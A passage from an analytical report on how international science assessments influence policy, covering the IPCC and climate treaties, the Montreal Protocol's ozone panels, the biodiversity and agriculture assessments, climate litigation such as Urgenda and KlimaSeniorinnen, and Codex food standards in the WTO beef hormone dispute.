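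A week later, ministers agreed on a text that welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use the information in it. According to the think tank C2ES (2018), negotiators had removed a passage summarising the key findings.

REDD-Monitor, a website critical of carbon offsetting, asked whether any of this mattered, given that keeping fossil fuels in the ground was not on the agenda. It is hard to find any effect of the missing word on emissions. The fight did bring the report publicity, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–15 December 2018* (2018) describes a "media tsunami" that may have compensated for the weak text. The refusal did not keep the findings out for long. In 2021 all four governments, including the United States under a new president, accepted the Glasgow pact, which included the report's figures, although the science had changed little since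 2018.

Recognition therefore has some value to states, though less than the quarrel suggests. A government that wants to use a report can do so without the conference's approval, as Britain was already doing in December 2018. Recognition matters most to countries like the Maldives, which have little money or trade to bargain with and rely on reminding larger states of what they have accepted. Courts have since used the 1.5°C goal in a way that few delegates in Katowice were discussing.

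### Targets and emissions

Emissions have not fallen in line with the figures. The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about as much as in 2024, according to UNEP's latest annual comparison of pledges and goals. Its summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), states that the chance of holding warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot "has been lost". In the best case still possible, warming would probably peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and have about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

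| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in emissions needed for that path | 18% | 45% |
| Cut if countries carry out their new pledges in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Both rows count from 2025, so this 45% differs from the 45% in the Glasgow pact. Delay has made the outcome worse and the task harder. The earlier benchmark, 43% below 2019 levels by 2030, required cuts averaging 5.0% a year, while the new path requires 5.7% a year between 2025 and 2035. The new path also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and UNEP is not sure that is possible.

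Warming would reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep their promises, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a draft decision for the COP31 conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, states that the Paris Agreement "is working" because expected warming has fallen from more than 4°C to around 2.6°C. That comparison uses the high end of the old projections and a new figure that assumes countries will carry out their pledges, which they have yet to do. A fairer measure is the change in projections based on current policies, which have fallen by about 1°C since 2015, according to Health Policy Watch.

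A fall of 1°C would still spare people a great deal of harm, but it is hard to know how much of the fall to credit to the treaty, let alone to the IPCC. Emissions grew by 0.8% a year over the past decade, about half the rate of the preceding quarter-century. Over the same decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but also that solar and wind power have spread faster than the most optimistic forecasts. Cheap solar panels appeal to governments whether or not they have read an IPCC report.

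The Antalya draft also recalls that the IPCC had "indicated" that developed countries must cut emissions by 25 to 40% from 1990 levels by 2020, "which was not achieved". The range comes from the panel's fourth assessment, published in 2007, which described what certain scenarios implied for those countries. At a conference in Bali later that year, some governments wanted the range in the negotiating mandate, but the United States opposed this, and the mandate instead cited the relevant pages in a footnote. Nineteen years later, developing countries could still use the range to criticise developed countries for missing it.

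Even so, the draft failed. The European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for insisting on those references when many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. The two accounts disagree about who was unreasonable, but in both the dispute is over fossil fuels and finance.

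### Did the IPCC make the treaties possible?

Supporters of the IPCC often credit it with a decisive part in all three agreements, and for the 1992 convention they have a reasonable case. A convention with near-universal membership needed a description of the problem that the United States, Saudi Arabia and India would all accept, and no other body had governments from every region as members. National academies and independent conferences had produced similar findings, but governments could dismiss those as the opinions of outsiders. However, the ozone treaties had already given diplomats a model to follow, and the IPCC did not cause the public alarm of 1988, since it first met only in November of that year. Without the IPCC, governments would probably still have agreed on a convention in the 1990s, though perhaps later and with fewer members.

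The claim that an IPCC report led to the Kyoto Protocol is weak. Governments decided to negotiate the protocol before the report came out, and they set the emissions targets through bargaining.

The Paris Agreement is better evidence for the sceptical view, in which governments decide on other grounds and then borrow scientific language. The island states wanted a 1.5°C goal because of their geography. They had it adopted before the IPCC could describe how to reach it, and in its special report the IPCC answered a question that diplomats had framed. The report then had more influence than the sceptical view suggests. In 2015 a government could endorse 1.5°C without knowing what that implied for its power stations. After the report appeared in October 2018, the goal came with a date for net zero emissions, around 2050, that anyone could compare with national plans. Britain raised its target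 from an 80% cut to net zero within nine months. British ministers had been considering a tighter target before the report, so the IPCC was not solely responsible, but it is hard to see why so many governments would have settled on 2050 if the scenarios had pointed to 2070.

The modellers could have published the same date without the IPCC, but governments would not have commissioned and approved it. The IPCC has had much less influence over how countries divide the emissions cuts. None of the three agreements takes any country's required cut from an IPCC report, and emissions depend on those national cuts.

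## Ozone, biodiversity and agriculture: what a link to a treaty changes

Governments in Katowice could spend hours debating whether to welcome an IPCC report because the climate treaties did not specify what they should do with it next. The ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, does specify this. It limits chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, where the gas absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Its members have to review those limits at least every four years and consult expert panels first. The main international assessments of biodiversity and agriculture have had no such guaranteed role, so comparing them with the ozone panels gives some idea of how much difference that role makes.

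### A duty to review, but not to obey

Article 6 of the Protocol requires members to convene panels of experts at least a year before each review of their controls, and to decide what the panels will cover. The panels then have a year to report. Members must base the review on the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, but they don't have to agree with the panels or tighten the controls. The reports are therefore as non-binding as the IPCC's, but a government that dislikes a finding cannot keep the subject off the agenda.

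There are now three panels. One assesses the state of the ozone layer, and another how its thinning affects people, plants and sea life. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), works out whether the users of a chemical could manage without it and what that would cost. Each of its five committees has about twenty members and covers a group of uses, such as foams, firefighting or refrigeration. Some of TEAP's experts come from the industries concerned.

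The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer* describes how the technology panel works. Governments nominate and appoint its members, who serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a government or an employer. Observers cannot attend its meetings. The panel reports by consensus, records minority views and does not recommend policy, and governments do not approve its text.

Governments negotiate every line of an IPCC summary but are not required to respond to it in any particular way. Under the Montreal Protocol, they must hold a review but leave the panels' wording alone, and they argue instead about what to do. In the first review, according to the Ozone Secretariat, a working group of governments was responsible for combining the panels' reports and drafting recommendations.

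The review matters more because not every change needs a new treaty. Article 2 of the Protocol lets members change the schedule for chemicals the treaty already lists through a quicker process called an adjustment. The secretariat sends the proposed schedule to all members at least six months before they meet. Members try to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can adopt the schedule by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The decision binds every member, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice. No parliament has to ratify it. A few determined governments can block a decision in the climate talks, but governments that oppose an adjustment know that the rest could outvote them.

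Adding a new chemical to the list is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments agreed to both kinds of change in Copenhagen in November 1992. The adjustments took effect for all members on 22 September 1993, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). The amendment did not come into force until June 1994.

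### How the CFC limits tightened

The most important chemicals on the list were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronic circuits. The original Article 2 required developed countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then cut it to half its 1986 level by mid-1998, but the treaty set no date for ending it.

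Four panels began work in October 1988, with technology and economics still covered by separate panels. They had drafted their conclusions by the following July, and UNEP's *Note by the Executive Director* (1989) summarised them for governments. The panels found that the ozone hole over Antarctica might never close, even if every country complied with the 1987 limits. Cutting CFCs by 95 to 98% by 2000 and ending them by about 2005 was technically feasible. Cost did not seem to be an obstacle, provided poorer countries could get help paying for substitutes. Each year of delay might add a decade to the ozone layer's recovery.

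The note recommended a 95% cut by 2000 and a complete phase-out by 2005. Members were due to meet in London in June 1990, and under the six-month rule proposals had to reach them by the end of December. The working group that met in Nairobi in late August therefore had to start drafting amendments almost as soon as it had read the science.

In London, governments went further than UNEP had recommended. They adopted adjustments to end CFC use by 2000 and promised to meet again in 1992 with the aim of speeding up the schedule. They also set up a fund for developing countries. In 1991 the technology panel reported that CFC use would fall to half its 1986 level by 1992, three years ahead of the London schedule, and that countries could eliminate practically all of it between 1995 and 1997. The next year, governments brought the final date forward to 1996 in the Copenhagen adjustments.

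| Cut in CFC use from 1986 level | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | July 1993 | | |
| 50% | July 1998 | 1995 | |
| 75% | | | 1994 |
| 85% | | 1997 | |
| 100% | no date | 2000 | 1996 |

These dates applied to developed countries, with exemptions for uses that members agreed were essential. Developing countries had until 2010, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A*.

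The order of events suggests that governments were not following their experts when they made the London decision. The European Community had decided in March 1989, before the panels reported, to end CFC use by 2000. President Bush announced the same goal for the United States the next day, provided that safe substitutes were available. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, also points out that the major producers had already committed themselves to an eventual phase-out. The year 2000 was therefore a political choice, and the panels' contribution was to show that it was close to achievable. Copenhagen is better evidence of the panels' influence, since governments there chose a date within the range that the technology panel had just called feasible.

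The technology panel also made it harder for companies to claim that they could not do without a chemical. Electronics manufacturers had insisted that nothing could replace CFC-113, the solvent they used to clean circuit boards. In 1988 AT&T and a smaller firm, Petroferm, announced that a naturally derived product could clean them instead. Other manufacturers found their own methods, and world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. The panel concluded that industry could eliminate 90 to 95% of its use of ozone-depleting solvents by 2000. At the London meeting the makers of methyl chloroform, another solvent, lobbied to keep it off the list of controlled substances and lost. Negotiators needed advice from people who knew how to clean circuit boards, as well as from atmospheric scientists, to judge the makers' case.

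The panels were sometimes too cautious. In 1989 they thought countries could cut emissions of halons, which are used to fight fires, by 50 to 60% by 1997, and warned that a complete phase-out would increase the risk of fire damage. Three years later governments agreed to end halon production and use by 1994, except for essential uses. Such estimates go out of date quickly once industry starts trying to make cuts, which is a good reason to require new ones every few years.

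### Scientists or chemical companies?

Political scientists disagree about why governments acted so quickly on ozone. Peter Haas, in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), gives most of the credit to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. On his account, they gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both to write their policies. They persuaded some decision-makers and took over some decision-making channels. Above all, they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, which changed the situation for every other government and company. He drew on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, and on documents from UNEP and the US State Department.

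The events of March 1988 fit his account well. On 15 March a NASA panel published findings that cast doubt on whether the new treaty would protect the ozone layer. Later that month DuPont endorsed a complete end to CFC production. Its managers said afterwards that the growing scientific evidence had led them to do so.

Falkner accepts that this supports Haas but thinks it leaves out too much. The NASA findings were not conclusive and did not prescribe a policy. Most industries that used CFCs had access to the same findings and still defended the 1987 limits as a reasonable compromise. DuPont could have done the same, but it had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the programme in 1986, and it hoped that by moving first it could help officials design an orderly phase-out. It also had little to lose, because CFCs brought in only 2% of its revenue, at below-average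 margins. Hoechst, the largest German producer, earned 0.5% of its turnover from CFCs. In April 1989 it announced that it would stop making them by 1995, which helped Germany push the rest of Europe towards an earlier phase-out.

There were also few producers to persuade. Thirteen companies from around the world founded the joint programmes that tested the safety of substitutes, and the largest companies expected to sell those substitutes. The smaller producers could not match their research budgets.

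The United States also had a reason to act that was unrelated to selling chemicals. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying with the original Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of around $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths over the following century and beyond. If the United States had cut its CFCs alone, the benefits would still have been worth about $1.4 trillion. By these figures, the country was not in a prisoner's dilemma, because it would have gained even by acting alone.

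The figures also show why Haas's explanation and the economic one are hard to separate. The $3.6 trillion estimate depends on scientists' findings about how much ozone CFCs destroy, how much more ultraviolet light then reaches the ground, and how many cancers follow. Scientific findings also prompted DuPont to look for substitutes. It first did so in the 1970s, after the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs were destroying ozone. It started again in 1986, the year after British researchers reported the ozone hole. Without the science, a company had no reason to replace a product that was cheap, safe to handle and nonflammable.

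Haas therefore better explains why anyone wanted limits on CFCs, and probably when DuPont changed its mind, while Falkner better explains how fast each chemical went out of use. His best evidence is what happened to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which companies sold as a replacement for CFCs that did less damage to ozone. DuPont and the French company Elf Atochem had invested heavily in HCFCs and lobbied to keep them. In 1995 the technology panel concluded that developed countries could stop using HCFCs by 2015, but at an unjustifiably high cost, because cooling equipment would last well beyond that date. Governments settled on 2020, with another ten years to service existing machines.

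CFCs and HCFCs came under the same treaty, panels and scientific community, yet developed countries' deadline for phasing out HCFCs was more than twenty years later than their deadline for CFCs. Part of the gap is justified because HCFCs do less harm, but the rest is hard to explain without the money that companies had invested in making HCFCs.

In *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery*, Andersen, Rockström and colleagues list the respected panels as one of seven reasons for the treaty's success, along with its fund for developing countries and strong compliance. Several of these writers helped to run the treaty's institutions, so they are not neutral judges, but their list is compatible with both explanations.

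### What the duty cannot do

The Montreal Protocol has had better results than any other global environmental treaty. By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The Protocol started with eight chemicals and now covers almost a hundred. Andersen and colleagues, citing the 2022 scientific assessment, report that the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The chemicals last so long that progress is hard to see in any one year. In 2026 the weather caused a greater loss of ozone over Antarctica, but NOAA (2026) considers the long-term recovery still on track.

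Members have moved more slowly where they could not use an adjustment. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many uses, do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Island states proposed adding them to the Protocol in 2009, but governments agreed only in 2016, in an amendment adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, that each country then had to ratify. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

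Members can also respond to a report by asking for more analysis. When they returned to Kigali in November 2026, the science and technology panels told them that the atmosphere contained more HFC-23, one of the most potent of these gases, than countries' reported emissions could explain. Members encouraged one another to share data voluntarily and asked the science panel for further analysis. They discussed building more monitoring stations, especially in the global south, but could not agree on how host countries would operate them.

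Even so, the panels could find the discrepancy without anyone's permission, because scientists can measure the gases in the air and do not have to rely on what governments or companies choose to report. The 2022 assessment similarly found that factories using HFCs, HCFCs and CFCs to make other chemicals were releasing more of these gases than expected (International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026)). The next assessment is due at the end of 2026, and its executive summary is already out (NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026)).

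### Biodiversity: a panel beside the treaty

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012, modelled it largely on the IPCC, and approve its summaries line by line. It is separate from the Convention on Biological Diversity, whose members had ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment in 1995. The convention's members can ask IPBES for reports, and their own scientific advisory body studies the results. But the convention does not oblige its members to reconsider their targets when IPBES publishes a report.

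The best-known IPBES finding is that around a million species of animals and plants face extinction, many within decades. It comes from the Global Assessment, whose summary governments approved in Paris in May 2019. The figure is an extrapolation from an estimate of about 8 million species, of which 5.5 million are insects. In the groups that biologists have studied well, about a quarter of species are threatened, and the assessment applies that share to all species other than insects. Much less is known about insects, so it uses a tentative figure of 10% for them. The two parts add up to slightly more than a million.

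In December 2022 the convention's members adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which has 23 targets for 2030. Its opening paragraphs cite the Global Assessment and repeat the finding about a million species. IPBES had also ranked the five main causes of loss: changes in land and sea use, direct exploitation such as fishing and logging, climate change, pollution, and invasive species. The framework's first eight targets cover all five. The framework clearly drew on the assessment, which likely influenced how negotiators divided up the problem.

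The framework's most famous target is governments' promise to conserve 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030. Conservationists had campaigned for it for years, and a coalition of governments led by Costa Rica and France took it up. IPBES had not recommended it. The 1.5°C goal had entered the Paris Agreement in much the same way.

Later events show how weak the link is. The convention's members adopted the framework as a decision, not a protocol, so its targets are not binding in the way the CFC schedule is. Members asked one another to revise their national plans by their next conference, in Cali, Colombia, in late 2024, but only 44 of the 196 had done so by the time it ended. The members had also fully met none of the twenty global targets they had previously set for 2020.

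The lack of a duty to respond is only part of the explanation. A government can ban a chemical that a handful of companies make, but species decline because of the decisions of millions of farmers, fishers, builders and loggers. They would still have no substitute for land if a treaty required a review every four years.

### Agriculture: an assessment without a treaty

The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) was not linked to a treaty. The World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization started it in 2002. About 400 experts examined how research and farming methods could reduce hunger and poverty without ruining the soil, water and climate. They concluded that business as usual was no longer an option, and argued that governments and researchers should focus less on raising yields alone and more on small farmers, local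 knowledge and ecological methods.

In April 2008 governments met in Johannesburg to approve the summaries, and 58 eventually did. The United States, Canada and Australia, all major food exporters, did not fully approve the main summary and recorded reservations, particularly about how the report dealt with trade and biotechnology. Monsanto and Syngenta, two of the largest seed and pesticide companies, had already left the process, unhappy with what the drafts said about genetically modified crops.

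The report was timely, because food prices had risen steeply and there had been riots in several countries. It also had a good claim to legitimacy by the usual criteria, since farmers' groups, campaigners and companies sat alongside governments on the body that oversaw it. But no conference had to discuss it, nor did any official have to reply. The World Bank had published its own major report on agriculture six months earlier and could use that instead. Supporters of ecological farming still cite the IAASTD, and it probably helped them get a hearing in UN bodies, but it is difficult to name a law or a budget that changed because of it.

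A treaty might not have saved the agriculture assessment. The three exporters would presumably have fought the same conclusions in a treaty conference, and could have blocked them if it worked by consensus. But a duty to respond would have made the report harder to ignore. Without one, the three governments had to explain their reservations only once, in an annex.

### A summary that governments could not agree on

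The *Global Environment Outlook* is UNEP's general survey of the environment. It covers climate, biodiversity, land, pollution and waste together, so the parties to no single treaty are responsible for responding to it. Governments commission it through the UN Environment Assembly, UNEP's governing body, and approved the summary of the sixth edition in January 2019.

The seventh edition of UNEP's Global Environment Outlook involved 287 scientists from 82 countries. Government delegates meeting in Nairobi at the end of October 2025 failed to approve its Summary for Policymakers. The United States, Saudi Arabia and several other countries objected to passages on fossil fuels, plastics and other subjects. UNEP published the full report that December with an executive summary by the scientists instead of a summary approved by governments. Robert Watson, one of the co-chairs, accused a small number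 of countries of hijacking the process.

This was a worse outcome than in Berlin in 2014, where delegates deleted the income groups and approved the rest. The subject and the politics of 2025 must explain part of the failure, because IPBES has kept getting its summaries approved without any treaty duty behind them. The objectors may also have had little to lose, since no decision depended on the summary. IPCC delegates who block a summary deprive the next climate conference of a document it would use, which gives even reluctant governments some reason to finish it.

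The scientists' findings were published without the backing that comes with government approval. This was a smaller loss than the headlines suggested, because no delegate had weakened the language.

### Does the treaty link make the difference?

| Body | Who approves the text | Who must respond | Clearest uptake | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol panels | The experts themselves | Members of the Protocol, at least every four years | End of CFC use moved to 1996 | Slow limits on HCFCs |
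| IPBES | Governments, line by line | Nobody | Analysis of threats in the 2022 framework | Few national plans revised on time |
| IAASTD | Governments | Nobody | Arguments for ecological farming | No treaty or agency took it up |
| *Global Environment Outlook*, seventh edition | Governments, for the summary | Nobody | None clear yet | No approved summary |

Four cases are too few to show that the duty to respond is decisive, although the table makes it look that way. Governments accept strict procedures more readily when they think they can solve the problem. They wrote the ozone panels into the Protocol in 1987, when DuPont already supported some international limits. Some of the panels' influence may therefore come from the conditions that made governments willing to create the duty.

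Differences in scientific leadership do not explain the pattern, because Watson took part in both the most effective assessments of this kind and two of the least effective, using broadly similar methods. He led international ozone assessments at NASA in the 1980s, chaired the IPCC, directed the IAASTD, chaired IPBES while it wrote the Global Assessment and co-chaired the seventh *Global Environment Outlook*.

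The ozone treaty itself provides the strongest case for a duty to hold reviews. Between 1989 and 1992, the prospects for substitutes improved faster than anyone had predicted. Members had to hold reviews and could adjust the schedule without ratification, so they turned each improvement into a binding deadline within a year or two. If they had needed a new treaty each time, DuPont and Hoechst might have stopped making CFCs just as early, but companies with less to gain from substitutes could have continued for longer. The duty helped members act quickly when conditions were favourable, but nothing in the record suggests that it could have created those conditions.

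A better test may come from the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution, which governments founded in Punta del Este, Uruguay, in June 2025. It resembles the IPCC and IPBES, and no treaty obliges its members to act on its reports or to review their controls in response. But some of the chemicals it could study already fall under treaties with stronger procedures. Under the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals, a scientific committee recommends which substances to add, and the convention's members must take due account of its advice when they decide. A new listing binds most of them unless they opt out.

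The panel will therefore work on some substances that a treaty committee can take up and on others that no treaty covers. If the duty to respond matters as much as the ozone record suggests, governments can be expected to act sooner on the substances covered by a treaty, even when the evidence of harm is equally good and substitutes cost about the same. Researchers could test this by choosing matched pairs now, with one chemical from each group, before the panel has assessed either.

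## How courts and trade rules give advice legal force

The members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in advance to consider their panels' reports. No government made such a promise about the IPCC, yet in 2019 the highest court in the Netherlands ordered the Dutch state to cut emissions by a percentage that came from an IPCC report. The European Convention on Human Rights already bound the state, and the judges used the IPCC's figure to work out what the Convention required. World trade rules give legal effect to food standards in a similar way, and a Californian consumer law does so for cancer classifications, but both name the international body in advance.

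### Urgenda: how a range became an order

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, asked the courts to order the state to cut emissions to 40%, or at least 25%, below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The government was aiming for 20% as part of a European Union target. Urgenda relied on the IPCC's 2007 range of 25 to 40% for developed countries, which came from a scenario with a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

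The state replied that this range was not legally binding. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) agreed, and ruled against the state anyway. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. The Convention protects life and private and family life, so a state must take suitable measures when it knows of a real and immediate risk to its residents. Climate change is such a risk, even if the worst harm is decades away.
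2. Each state must do its part, however small its share of the world's emissions.
3. Politicians normally decide how large that part is. But judges who interpret the Convention may look for "common ground" among states, and a text that binds nobody can be evidence of it.
4. Governments had cited the range of 25 to 40% at one climate conference after another, including those in Cancún, Durban and Doha.
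5. The state therefore had to achieve at least the bottom of the range, unless it could show that a smaller cut was responsible.

The state failed at the last step, partly because of its own record. Until 2011 it had aimed for a 30% cut, and in 2009 its environment minister had told parliament that 25 to 40% was needed to stay on a credible track. The state now argued that it could catch up after 2020, but did not explain how. Its own path to 2050 implied a 28% cut by 2020, according to the answer the appeal court received when it asked.

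The argument is weakest where it applies a range for a group of countries to one of them. The IPCC's range covered developed countries together, and the IPCC had not worked out a share for the Netherlands. The judges answered that the climate treaties make each state responsible for itself, that Dutch emissions per person were high, and that the state had given no reason why it should do less than the group. These grounds are sensible, but they are legal and moral rather than scientific. The judges also called the range a "target", although the IPCC had not recommended it.

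The order was binding but let the state choose its measures. The Netherlands met the 25% target in 2020, according to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, but missed that level in later years, partly because emissions rose again after the Covid-19 lockdowns. The ruling was therefore only partly responsible for the 2020 result.

### KlimaSeniorinnen: a duty to set a number

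KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little to protect them from the effects of warming. In April 2024, in its first case of this kind, the court found a violation of the right to private and family life by sixteen votes to one, according to its *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024). The court's judgments bind the states it rules against.

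The judges first used the IPCC's work to establish the facts. They accepted that human-caused climate change threatens human rights, that the risks would be lower if warming stopped at 1.5°C, and that the world was not doing enough to achieve this. They relied on these facts to find a duty to protect people from serious harm.

Switzerland had not calculated a national carbon budget, meaning the total amount it could still emit, and argued that there was no established method for doing so. The court rejected this defence, relying partly on the importance that the IPCC attaches to carbon budgets, and treated the lack of any such figure as a serious gap in Swiss law. It could not take the figure itself from an IPCC report, because the IPCC does not divide the global budget between countries.

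Baehr (2025), who was the association's lead counsel, argues that Switzerland must now adopt a fair carbon budget compatible with 1.5°C and pass laws to match. The judgment is somewhat less strict, since it also allows an equivalent way of quantifying future emissions. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, the Swiss government said in August 2024 that it already met the court's requirements on climate policy. It also criticised the court for interpreting the Convention too broadly. A committee of European governments supervises Switzerland's response to the judgment, but it cannot set the country's carbon budget.

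### Two opinions that bind nobody

The other two rulings are advisory opinions, in which a court answers a legal question without deciding a dispute. They don't bind states, but lawyers cite them in cases where the ruling is binding.

A group of small island states asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what the UN's 1982 convention on the oceans required of states in relation to climate change. The convention requires its members to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution, which it defines as harmful substances or energy introduced by humans. In its opinion of May 2024, ITLOS (2024) matched IPCC findings to each part of that definition. The ocean absorbs about a quarter of the carbon dioxide that people emit, which is a substance, and over nine-tenths of the extra heat that global warming has trapped, which is energy. Warming and acidification harm marine life.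 The tribunal therefore concluded that greenhouse gas emissions are marine pollution and that the convention applies to them, although it never mentions climate change.

The tribunal was more cautious about how much states must do. Some participating governments and organisations argued that, given the science, states had to take every measure needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. Others objected that this would turn scientific information into a legal obligation. The tribunal held that science plays a "crucial role" but cannot settle the matter alone, because a state's means and capabilities also count.

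The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, answered a broader question from the General Assembly in July 2025. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* reports that before the hearings the judges took the unusual step of meeting privately with the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, and eight other scientists. In its opinion, the court relied on IPCC findings about rising seas, extreme weather and damage to ecosystems to conclude that accumulated emissions are causing "significant harm" to the climate system. When there is a risk of such harm, states have a duty under customary international law to prevent it, even if they are outside the climate treaties. The court did not decide whether climate change had caused any particular state's injury, which judges would have to determine case by case.

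The IPCC's influence on another part of the opinion was less direct. The court concluded that 1.5°C, not "well below 2°C", had become the primary goal of the Paris Agreement, because the parties to the agreement had resolved to pursue the lower limit in Glasgow in 2021 and again in Dubai in 2023. Under the law of treaties, such decisions can count as agreements about what a treaty means. Governments are therefore not free to put whatever they like in their national climate plans, which must together be capable of meeting the 1.5°C goal. Because conference decisions can have this legal effect, the delegations that refused to "welcome" the IPCC's 1.5°C report in Katowice had more reason to worry about their wording than was obvious at the time.

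### Why government approval matters to judges

Judges cannot check a climate model, and they dislike choosing between rival experts, which they can avoid if both sides accept the same account of the facts. A government whose delegates agreed to every line of an IPCC summary cannot easily argue in court that the summary is wrong. ITLOS explained the IPCC's approval procedure in some detail and observed that no participant had challenged the reports' authority. The Dutch judges noted that the IPCC is both an intergovernmental and a scientific organisation, and that the Netherlands is a member. In KlimaSeniorinnen, the European court also mentioned how the IPCC reviews, approves and corrects its reports.

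The rulings also rely on findings that governments did not approve line by line. The range in Urgenda was never in the Summary for Policymakers. It came from a box in chapter 13 of the 2007 mitigation report and gained its legal weight from what governments later said about it. ITLOS also took its figure for the ocean's uptake of carbon dioxide from a chapter. It seems to be enough for judges that governments have accepted the chapters. If governments delete a finding from a summary, a lawyer can therefore still take it from the full report.

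Governments might have accepted the science in court even if they had not approved it. The Dutch state never disputed the danger of climate change. Government approval probably saved the judges time and gave them some protection against the charge that they had chosen their own experts.

### Food standards and the beef hormones dispute

In the climate cases, judges decided after a report came out whether and how to use it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) made that choice in advance for food. Its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, in force since January 1995, refers to the standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies set up in 1963. Codex standards are voluntary and cover, for example, how much of a veterinary drug may remain in meat. Member governments adopt them after a separate committee of scientists has assessed the evidence.

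Under the agreement, a country's rule is presumed lawful if it conforms to a Codex standard. A country may set a stricter rule, but if another member challenges the rule, the country must be able to show that it rests on a scientific assessment of the risk. Exporters therefore benefit considerably when a Codex standard supports their case.

The best-known test concerned growth hormones for cattle. American and Canadian farmers used them, but the European Community had banned them and, from 1989, barred imports of meat from treated animals. The scientific committee had found that the hormones were safe if farmers used them properly. In July 1995 Codex adopted standards for five of the six hormones in dispute, and the United States and Canada then challenged the ban at the WTO.

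A WTO panel ruled against the Europeans in 1997. It held that countries had to conform to Codex standards unless they could justify an exception, which would have made the standards close to compulsory. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this reading in January 1998. It held that governments had agreed to *base* their rules on international standards, and that it should not lightly assume they meant to turn recommendations into obligations. A country that departs from Codex does not have to justify its rule until the complaining country has made a case against it.

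The Europeans still lost, because they had no adequate risk assessment. They had submitted studies showing that the hormones could cause cancer, including reviews by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). The Appellate Body found that these described a general danger and did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. In 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to impose trade sanctions worth $116.8 million a year, and Canada a smaller amount. The Europeans kept the ban, commissioned more research and eventually settled the dispute by offering a larger quota for hormone-free beef. Codex standards helped to make the ban expensive, but it is still in force.

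### What legal consequences did to Codex

Codex usually adopts standards by consensus, but it adopted the hormone standards by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions, in a secret ballot six months after the WTO agreement took effect. In 2012 it adopted safe limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 votes to 67. The scientists had proposed the limits years earlier, but the European Union, China and others had held up their adoption.

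Governments rarely split so evenly on a scientific question. Several opponents of ractopamine had banned it at home, and a Codex standard would help exporters challenge those bans. Before 1995, a country that lost a vote could ignore the result at little legal risk. The close votes are consistent with governments fighting harder once losing carried more legal risk.

The legal change is only part of the explanation, though. Europe and the United States were already fighting over hormones in the 1980s, and Codex had declined to adopt the same standards in 1991. Most of its other standards still pass without a vote. The WTO agreement seems to have raised the stakes in existing trade disputes but made little difference elsewhere.

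Once the scientific committee's conclusions had legal force, the impartiality of its scientists also became a legal question. When the hormones dispute returned to the WTO in the 2000s, a panel consulted two experts who had taken part in the committee's assessments. The Appellate Body held in 2008 that this was unfair to the Europeans, because the experts were in effect being asked to judge their own work.

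### Glyphosate: one classification, many consequences

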